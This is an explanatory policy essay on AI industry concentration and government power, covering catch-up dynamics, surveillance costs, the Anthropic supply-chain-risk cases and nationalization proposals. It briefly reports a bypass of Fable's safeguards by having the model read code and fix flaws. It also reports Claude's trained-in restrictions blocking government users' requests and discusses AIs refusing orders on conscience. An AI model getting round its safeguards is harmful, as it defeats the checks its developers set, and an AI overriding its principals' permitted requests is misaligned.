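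A developer that withholds its best model can use it for research while competitors can neither use it nor train on its answers. Developers can also keep their methods secret. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Revenue has a similar effect, because a better model brings in more money for processors and staff. But OpenAI's larger revenue did not keep it ahead. At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion and OpenAI's was several times larger. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reached $9 billion by the end of the year and then more than tripled in three months. OpenAI tripled its revenue, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, in the year to August 2026, but by then Anthropic had overtaken it. Investors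 had been willing to pay for a follower's processors long before its sales could cover them.

Purchases of computing power are more worrying while chips are scarce, because every processor the leader buys is one that its rivals can't. A company with most of the new supply could run more experiments and larger models, and a rival's better ideas might not make up for that.

Several things help followers catch up. They can distill a model that the leader sells access to. They can also hire people who know the leader's methods, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Followers can also learn from what others publish. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but four months later DeepSeek had a comparable model and published both its weights and an account of the method.

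Theft could close a lead overnight, though the thief would still need the processors to run what it had stolen. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would slow China too, because China would have weaker models to distill and weaker algorithms to steal. China therefore lags by only several months partly because of American progress, and the model is unrealistic in assuming that the follower advances independently.

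Competitors can catch up through distillation, hiring, publication and theft, but all of these take time. A competitor cannot distill a model until it has access to that model, and a new employee may need months to rebuild what she worked on elsewhere. These channels have kept lags short in calendar time. But if the leader starts to make a year's progress in a month, a follower that copies everything two months late will be two years behind at today's rate of progress.

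Compute limits and diminishing returns slow the leader directly, however fast AI progresses. If AI researchers must wait for experiments to run, each additional researcher helps less. Ideas also tend to get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A similar trend in AI could keep p below 1 even after full automation. These limits are therefore the best reason to doubt that a lead would become permanent, although a shortage of computing power would slow a leader that owned most of it less than it would slow its rivals.

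### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects.

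In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial," because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an AI Futures Project estimate that the pretraining pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, because the next Claude may well arrive six weeks late while Anthropic's other research continues, and dangerous capabilities depend on much more than when one training run starts.

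Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making such a wait compulsory for all frontier companies, initially at 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both policies in the AI Futures Project's model, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's own estimates for earlier milestones are of the same order, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm the result.

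A pause by the leader alone can affect the lead more than the date. In the worked example, suppose the leader loses one month and the follower loses none. The lag shrinks from three months to two, and at month 23 the leader is twice as capable as the follower instead of four times as capable. A developer that fears losing its position therefore has a strong reason not to pause alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes this pressure and asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. Better security for model weights is probably necessary, but it helps preserve a lead by making it harder for followers to catch up through theft.

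### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

A single impressive model, such as Mythos, is weak evidence of an insurmountable lead, because competitors may have something similar a few months later. A lead that grew over two or three generations of models, measured on private tests and counting unreleased models, would be more serious. Even a lead that stayed the same number of months would not be entirely reassuring if the leader's capability kept doubling in less and less time, because those months would represent a larger gap in capability.

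METR's figures contain one possible early sign of a widening lead. Anthropic's scores have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Another possibility is that other companies are accelerating less, in which case Anthropic would be pulling away. Assessments with similar access at OpenAI and Google would help decide between these explanations.

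Automating the last human steps would be another sign, especially if the speedup kept rising well beyond twofold. People may not recognize this point when they reach it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

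How well-funded followers fare would be especially informative. If a rival had as many processors as the leader and hired several of the leader's senior researchers, but still fell further behind each quarter, that would suggest the leader's advantage came from AI it already had, which nobody else could buy or rebuild in time. A leader that stopped selling its best models and could still pay for its growth would be even harder to catch.

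The clearest evidence of an insurmountable lead would be the leader preventing others from catching up, for example by buying nearly all new processors or sabotaging competitors' data centers. Governments that wanted to prevent such a lead would have to act before then, on more ambiguous signs.

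## How many suppliers shift power from companies to governments

If no developer gains an insurmountable lead, governments, like other customers, can keep choosing among several. This competition weakens each company's veto over how governments use its product. That helps an army that needs equipment it can rely on, but also a government that wants to watch its own citizens, because it needs only one company to agree.

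### The chance that one company agrees

Suppose a government asks N companies for help with something most of them object to. Each refuses with probability r and pays no attention to what the others do. All of them refuse with probability r^N, so the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − r^N

If each company independently has an 80% chance of refusing the government, the chance that at least one complies is 20% with one company, 49% with three and 74% with six. Keeping that chance to 10% with six companies would require each to refuse more than 98% of the time.

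Real companies watch one another, hire from the same pool of engineers and work under the same laws. The table shows how much this could change the government's chance of finding a supplier.

| How the companies decide | One company | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refuses 80% of the time, independently | 20% | 49% | 74% |
| Each refuses 80% of the time, partly because of a shared norm | 20% | 39% | 48% |
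| Each refuses 80% of the time, and all decide alike | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each refuses 95% of the time, independently | 5% | 14% | 26% |

The case with a shared norm assumes that half the time the norm makes every company refuse. The rest of the time, each company refuses independently with probability 0.6, so its overall refusal rate is still 80%. Norms can therefore protect citizens by making companies refuse together as well as by making each one refuse more often. A law can go further by forbidding the government to buy as well as forbidding companies to sell. If officials obeyed such a law, the number of suppliers would not matter.

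One company's agreement can also lead others to agree, because refusing then prevents nothing and still loses them a contract. And no company can withhold an open-weight model once it is released. Its developer may have trained it to decline certain tasks, but a government with the weights can retrain it to do them. As soon as one open-weight model is good enough for the job, the government's chance of success is close to 100%, however many companies refuse.

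### What it would cost to watch every camera

Patel expects surveillance to reach that point soon. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated the cost of having AI monitor all of America's security cameras, assuming there are 100 million of them. That number is plausible, since the market research firm IHS Markit forecast in 2019 that the country would have 85 million by 2021. He also assumed that an open-source model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens.

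A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera produces 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 to process. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. That is about 30% of what the United States spent on intelligence in fiscal 2024.

The hardware to process this footage exists. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so one with 30 billion active parameters would need about 1.9 × 10^28 operations for a year of footage. An H100 processor working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1.5 million of them could process the year's footage in a year. Nvidia shipped about twice that much computing power in the last quarter of 2025. A model a tenth as large would need a tenth as many processors.

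The estimate leaves out several costs. The model has to write notes as well as read frames, and developers charge more for writing. Private owners have most of the cameras, and much of the footage stays on a local recorder, so the government would have to buy it, demand it or persuade people to hand it over. It would also have to match faces to names. On the other hand, software could skip the many frames in which nothing moves, and few governments would need to watch every parking lot.

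Patel then assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. Price data so far support this assumption. The investment firm a16z calculated in 2024 that the price of matching GPT-3 had fallen from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens in three years, or tenfold a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though it doubted that the fastest declines would last.

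Those declines began when only a large, expensive model could do the task. Patel starts from a model that is already small and cheap, so developers have less cost left to cut, and the memory shortage may keep processors expensive through 2027. A slower decline therefore seems likely, and the table shows how much difference that would make.

| Yearly price fall | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
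| Tenfold | $31.5 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| Threefold | $31.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| Twofold | $31.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

Patel said that by 2030 the surveillance might cost less than remodeling the White House. In December 2025 President Trump put the cost of his new White House ballroom at $400 million. The surveillance would cost less than that by 2030 if its cost fell threefold each year, so the forecast does not depend on the tenfold assumption. Even if the cost only halved each year, money would not be much of an obstacle for a government that wanted the system.

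### Why Patel relies on law and norms

Patel concludes that "individual acts of corporate courage" cannot prevent mass surveillance, because other developers soon match the models of any company that refuses. He praises Anthropic's refusal because it helps establish that Americans do not accept this use of AI. But he thinks a free society can protect itself only through laws and political norms that restrain the government, and he compares these to the norm against using nuclear weapons that developed after the Second World War.

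The comparison is somewhat optimistic. Everybody would notice a nuclear explosion, but an agency could run a model over camera footage for years without anyone outside knowing, much as the National Security Agency secretly collected phone records. His remedy therefore needs both a statute and courts or inspectors who can see what agencies do. He also understates current legal protection. He writes that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a third party, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Agencies that buy similar data from brokers argue that the ruling does not cover purchases.

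Patel considers another safeguard, giving AI systems morals of their own. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. In 1989 East German border guards did not fire on the crowds at the Berlin Wall. An AI with a conscience might refuse in the same way. Patel likes Amodei's suggestion that companies give their models different principles and let users choose among them. But governments could choose too, and one planning to spy on its citizens would pick the most obedient model available. More variety would make such a model easier to find.

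Technical safeguards could partly substitute for a norm. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) argues that the safeguards and monitoring in OpenAI's agreement with the department will matter more than the contract language. The post recommends that developers track the use of AI to collect, analyze or de-anonymize data on a mass scale, much as they track the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. If all the leading developers did this, they would refuse more often, and their refusals would be more correlated. The safeguards would still not cover an open-weight model running on the government's own computers.

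### Starlink and the case against supplier vetoes

The war in Ukraine shows why governments have good reason to want more suppliers. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian army came to depend on Elon Musk's Starlink to direct artillery and drones. No other company offered anything comparable. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet in Crimea and asked Musk to provide coverage there. He declined, and later explained that SpaceX, which owns Starlink, would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war."

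Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had switched off existing Starlink coverage around Crimea. Isaacson then corrected this, because Starlink had not been active there. Musk said that American sanctions barred him from turning it on without government approval, and that he would have done so if the president had ordered it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

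Musk may have been right about the danger of escalation, but Ukrainians had not elected him, he did not answer to their commanders, and he made the decision while an operation was under way. As part of its response, the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX in June 2023 for Starlink service in Ukraine, so that the service no longer depended on Musk's generosity. A second network of equal quality would have protected Ukraine better, because Ukrainians could have switched to it if one owner refused service.

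Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, applies similar reasoning to AI in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of "mission-critical" AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders cannot then be sure what the AI will do. Lawfare argued that the measures against Anthropic had serious legal problems, but agreed that Claude raised some real concerns about reliability.

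Claude differed from Starlink in two ways that weaken Thayer's case. Musk could change Starlink's coverage remotely, while Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model already on the department's systems. The department could also turn to other companies. Thayer's argument is stronger for a future army whose soldiers and analysts are mostly AIs, since replacing its supplier could mean replacing most of the army.

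### How one government can direct many companies

Adding suppliers does not protect them from the government and may make each one more vulnerable, because a government that can buy elsewhere loses little by punishing any one of them.

Procurement is the most direct method. Hegseth's January order put "any lawful use" into every AI contract the department signs, so a single clause reaches all its AI suppliers. Such contracts bring in little money. Anthropic's was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of its annualized revenue in August. Patel suggests that if AI becomes part of every product, technology companies forced to choose between their AI supplier and the Pentagon might well drop the Pentagon. But a government can put much more of a company's revenue at risk by acting on its customers. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's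 full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked it what the measures meant for them.

The government can also pressure the companies a developer depends on. Patel points out that officials could make dropping Anthropic an unspoken condition of its backers' federal contracts. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce third parties in order to suppress speech, but an unspoken condition is hard to prove.

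Antitrust law can affect AI developers through their investors. After winning a case against Google over its search monopoly, the Justice Department asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025. Nothing suggests that the department wanted to influence Anthropic's policies, but a less scrupulous administration could use such a request to threaten a developer.

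Patel also mentions permits for the power plants that data centers need. He probably overstates the federal government's control over them, since state and local agencies issue many of these permits. For example, the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, approved the gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data center. Federal approval matters more for nuclear reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses, and for projects on federal land.

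The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. It is unsettled whether the president could use it to make Anthropic supply a version of Claude without restrictions, because that might count as demanding a product the company does not make. In 2023, President Biden used a different part of the act in a single order that required developers of very large models across the industry to report their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

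Export controls give the US government power over bottlenecks outside the United States. In May 2020 the Commerce Department required foreign manufacturers to get a license before using American technology to make chips for Huawei. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that uses American equipment, stopped supplying Huawei that September. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China. In each case a government blocked sales that the supplier would have been happy to make.

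Other governments have similar powers. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told the country's big technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's processors. China's many developers compete hard with one another, but none could safely ignore such an instruction.

### Two designations and two courts

The measures against Anthropic tested how far American law limits this power. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that the company received two letters on March 4, 2026, designating it a supply chain risk. One relied on a provision Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military information systems, and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

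| | Earlier provision (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| While the case was pending | Judge suspended the designation on March 26 | Judges let it stand on April 8 |
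| Decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction in California also suspended Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. It left the department free to buy from another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order that kept the designation under the 2018 act in force.

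In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She noted that the government had changed its explanation. In mid-March Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of the model. The government also conceded that this risk would have existed whatever the contract said. Lin took the concession as evidence that the contract dispute alone had not caused the punishment. Anthropic lost only some claims against particular agencies and its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

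The department maintained its position, telling the D.C. Circuit that the August ruling did not decide the other case because the two designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) reported in early September that the administration was divided. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model as early as April.

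On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute about an operation overseas had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. He rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

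CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent over the meaning of "supply chain risk." The majority read "manipulate" as meaning only to operate or control something skillfully, which made a supplier's motive irrelevant. Henderson thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who sabotage products by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

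The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" partly explains why the courts disagreed. They also judged the same events differently. Some of the refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had helped resolve the problem. She also thought it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to the overseas operation. Katsas deferred more to the department on national security, and so gave more weight to its doubts.

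CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, has an interest in the outcome, but its worry about other contractors is reasonable. The ruling makes refusal riskier for every supplier at once. If fear of exclusion lowered each company's probability of refusing from 80% to 50%, a government with six suppliers would find a willing one 98% of the time.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The case was still pending in November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings favoring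 the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Even if the company won completely, the department would not have to buy Claude. But a win would protect the company's other business and its right to criticize the government, which may be enough to let it bear the consequences of refusing.

### Eighteen days without Fable

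The export controls on Anthropic's Fable did not depend on either designation. In a letter that arrived on June 12, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it shut down Fable that month.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat. It believed somebody had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic found that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them without a bypass. It wanted the government to block models only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

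The legal basis for the letter was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also concluded, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreign person anywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have it struck down.

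On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. It may have agreed willingly, since an executive order of June 2 had already set up voluntary cooperation on new models, but it may also have felt pressure after seeing a competitor lose its best products overnight.

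Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. He told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to DW, the letter listed commitments Anthropic had made, including to detect and deal with security problems proactively. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He may have meant only the model's security, but the word is broad enough to cover its political opinions too, and no statute defines it.

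Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, but this did not protect the company. If Anthropic was right, competition had already made the capability common, and the order removed one company's product without removing the danger. Customers could switch to OpenAI or Google during the shutdown, which made it less disruptive for the country and so easier for the government to impose.

### Counting governments as well as companies

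Several companies can restrain one another and still answer to a single government. How multipolar AI is therefore depends on who can give each company orders it must obey. The table shows who has that power over each of the main suppliers.

| Layer | Main companies | Governments with final authority |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
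| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| AI processors | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
| Leading closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States |
| Leading open-weight models | Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek | China, until the weights are public |

Counting suppliers by government instead of by company can give a very different result. Among processor designers, the concentration index in late 2025 was about 4,800 when each company counted separately. It rises to about 9,400, close to a monopoly, if the four American companies count as one. The three leading closed developers also count as one when grouped by government. Lithography has a single supplier by either count, but the Dutch government controls that monopoly, which gives it a say in American and Chinese plans that its own AI industry would not.

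Governments sometimes share final authority. Washington can press the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea because they depend on American technology and protection, but they can refuse, and American developers need their products. Open-weight models partly escape government control, because neither Beijing nor Washington could remove published weights from every private computer.

Whether to count companies or governments depends on the danger. Three American developers restrain one another if a chief executive tries to seize power, but they can restrain a president who turns AI against citizens only as far as the law lets them refuse. The American government is also not a single actor as long as courts can overrule a cabinet secretary, Congress can withhold money, and the Commerce Department can disagree with the Pentagon. If a president could ignore the courts and Congress, he would have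 final authority over all three companies, and adding a fourth American company would not reduce that authority.

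## Arrangements proposed for one developer and for many

Most proposals for governing transformative AI rest on an assumption, often unstated, about how many developers there will be. Public ownership or a single national project makes most sense if one developer is going to dominate, because someone must then decide whom it answers to. Testing rules, antitrust cases and laws on particular uses make more sense if several developers remain close in capability. A remedy suited to one situation can fail or do harm in the other. Merging three evenly matched companies would create the monopoly that people fear, while an antitrust suit would be far too slow against a company with an insurmountable lead.

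### Public ownership

Calls for public ownership multiplied in 2026, though few rested on a fear that one company would dominate. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026), from the free-market think tank CEI, quotes Trump as saying in June that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. Palantir CEO Alex Karp said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized," Fortune reported.

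*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarizes the case by economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett for nationalizing parts of the industry. They feared that criminals could use AI to attack power grids or design a pathogen, and that a handful of companies would turn their wealth into political power. They also thought the public deserved a dividend, since it had paid for much of the early research and produced the training data. Only the fear about political power concerns who controls AI, since a tax could pay for the dividend and safety rules can bind private companies.

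Senator Sanders's plan might even reduce the number of independent actors. If the government voted its shares, competing companies would have the same dominant shareholder. If it held shares without votes, it would receive money but have no say, and the democratic objection to private control would remain. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, add that companies may expect to gain more from favorable policies than they give up in stock, because the government would want to protect its investment. They prefer publicly run AI and a tax on energy.

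Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and the "soft" kind, in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that markets find out which ideas work by letting firms try many, whereas a government that co-owned AI would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address the risks with broad taxes and generally applicable regulations. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also opposes government stakes and called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026).

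Thierer's argument is persuasive as long as there is competition to protect. It applies much less to a company that nobody else can catch, because nationalizing that company would not stop rivals from discovering anything. He could still object, on separate grounds, that officials would run it badly.

Schneier on Security proposes nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic only if they fail financially. Congress would oversee their research as it does the national laboratories, while regulated local or regional utilities would run the data centers. The essay predicts failure because the best models are nearly interchangeable, lose their value within months, and face free competitors a few months behind. The plan is therefore designed for a market too competitive to be profitable. A company with an insurmountable lead would be unlikely to go bankrupt, so the government would have to buy it and pay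 the just compensation the Constitution requires. At the trillion-dollar valuations under discussion in June, one company would cost about five times what Congress spends on research each year.

The essay also proposes civil service pay and accepts that some employees would leave. If models do lose their value within months, a public laboratory that lost its best researchers would soon have few useful models. Defenders of the laboratory could reply that it would be worthwhile even if it didn't lead the field, since a sound public model would give citizens an alternative to private ones.

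Khanna says that "nationalize AI" lumps together models, infrastructure and applications. He thinks the case for nationalization is strongest for frontier models, but that even state ownership of those would probably make AI slower to develop and less capable. The United States could not nationalize the tightest bottlenecks anyway, because ASML is Dutch and most of TSMC's advanced plants are in Taiwan.

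### One Western project

Aschenbrenner proposes his project because he thinks ordinary regulation could not keep up with an intelligence explosion. In Situational Awareness, he imagines officials considering a three-month delay because of ambiguous signs that the next system might be unsafe. They then learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Somebody would have to decide within days, and he wants that person to be in a government chain of command. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. Once the danger had passed, private companies would develop civilian uses.

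Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined such a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. Hadshar and Davidson found the effects on racing and security hard to predict, but expected a merger to concentrate power.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, though regulation could also slow it. Some of the competition is useful, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western processors might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but China might pool its own processors, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically difficult for a project founded to beat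 China, however long its lead.

A single developer could also be either easier or harder to secure. Spies would have fewer organizations to break into, and the government could help protect the one that remained. But that organization would be a more valuable target, and if it were very large, it might have more employees and buildings to guard than the separate companies had.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effects on power. Without Western rivals, fewer outside experts could detect a hidden loyalty in the project's models, and the project would have no commercial need to sell its best system. A president can also control one project much more closely than five. They consider several safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access, or forbidding the project to lobby, buy political advertising or invest in the media. But a government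 can repeal its own safeguards, whereas competing companies share their products because they need customers. They tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good, and they think nobody should be very confident that it would do good.

Aschenbrenner would reply that several private companies cannot withstand Chinese espionage, and that stolen models make every other safeguard irrelevant. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to adopt it. If they are right, the merger loses its best justification; if not, the question becomes whether anyone can design a safe merged project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) addresses that question by assuming a US government project and proposing seven features to make it less dangerous.

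Some supporters say centralization is inevitable, so the government might as well prepare for it. Hadshar and Davidson dispute this partly on economic grounds. Suppose an AGI project costs $500 billion and the whole market brings in $1.2 trillion. Two projects that split the market equally would each take in $600 billion and make a profit, so high costs alone need not leave only one project. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about the scale and military importance of AI but denies that a government takeover follows from them.

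*Superintelligence Strategy* objects that a national project would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an American compound in the desert, visible to satellites and staffed partly by Chinese nationals, because many leading researchers are Chinese. They doubt that China would wait for the compound to produce a superintelligence and then take orders from it. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer other countries the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them, but they would have to trust a country they could no longer resist.

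### A project owned by several governments

The case for a multinational project assumes that one developer will dominate and that people outside its home country deserve some control over it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how governments might build AGI together, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. One model that Forethought researchers discuss is Intelsat, the organization through which governments built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat sold a commercial service, and its members voted according to their shares. The United States began in 1964 with 61% of the votes and accepted a limit of 40% in the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973.

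Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States gave up its majority despite a long technological lead, but no country could have used Intelsat's satellites to conquer the world. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium for AI than in an American project.

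Aschenbrenner's inner circle of allies would be easier to assemble. He compares it to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against others without mutual consent. But in 1946 Congress prohibited sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, and the British had to build their own bomb. An ally would therefore want more than a promise. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan might get it, because an American project would need their machines, chips and materials for years. Britain or Canada would have much less to bargain with.

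### Laws on what people and governments do with AI

Patel expects many developers, so he would regulate how AI is used, regardless of who built the model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he proposed banning destructive uses that would also be unacceptable if a human carried them out, such as launching a cyberattack. These laws would also cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Rules for developers cannot control what those people do after a model is released.

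Most such acts are already crimes, however, and prosecution comes after the damage. The threat of prosecution may deter a company with property to lose, but it is unlikely to deter a terrorist who expects to die. Legislators can partly address this by banning preparation too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits making and stockpiling the weapons, and its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. A person preparing a pathogen with a downloaded model does not need a plant that an inspector would notice, so for the worst uses the law also has to regulate the model itself.

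Patel wants separate laws to limit what the government does with AI, and Amodei has suggested some provisions. Agencies could no longer get around privacy protections by buying Americans' data in bulk. Neither the armed forces nor the police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and such weapons abroad would have to respond to courts and legislation as well as to commanders. Anyone facing a lawsuit or penalty from the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using in the case. That right would be fairly easy to honor if several developers sold good models, but under a state monopoly the government would have to lend its opponent the same system it was using.

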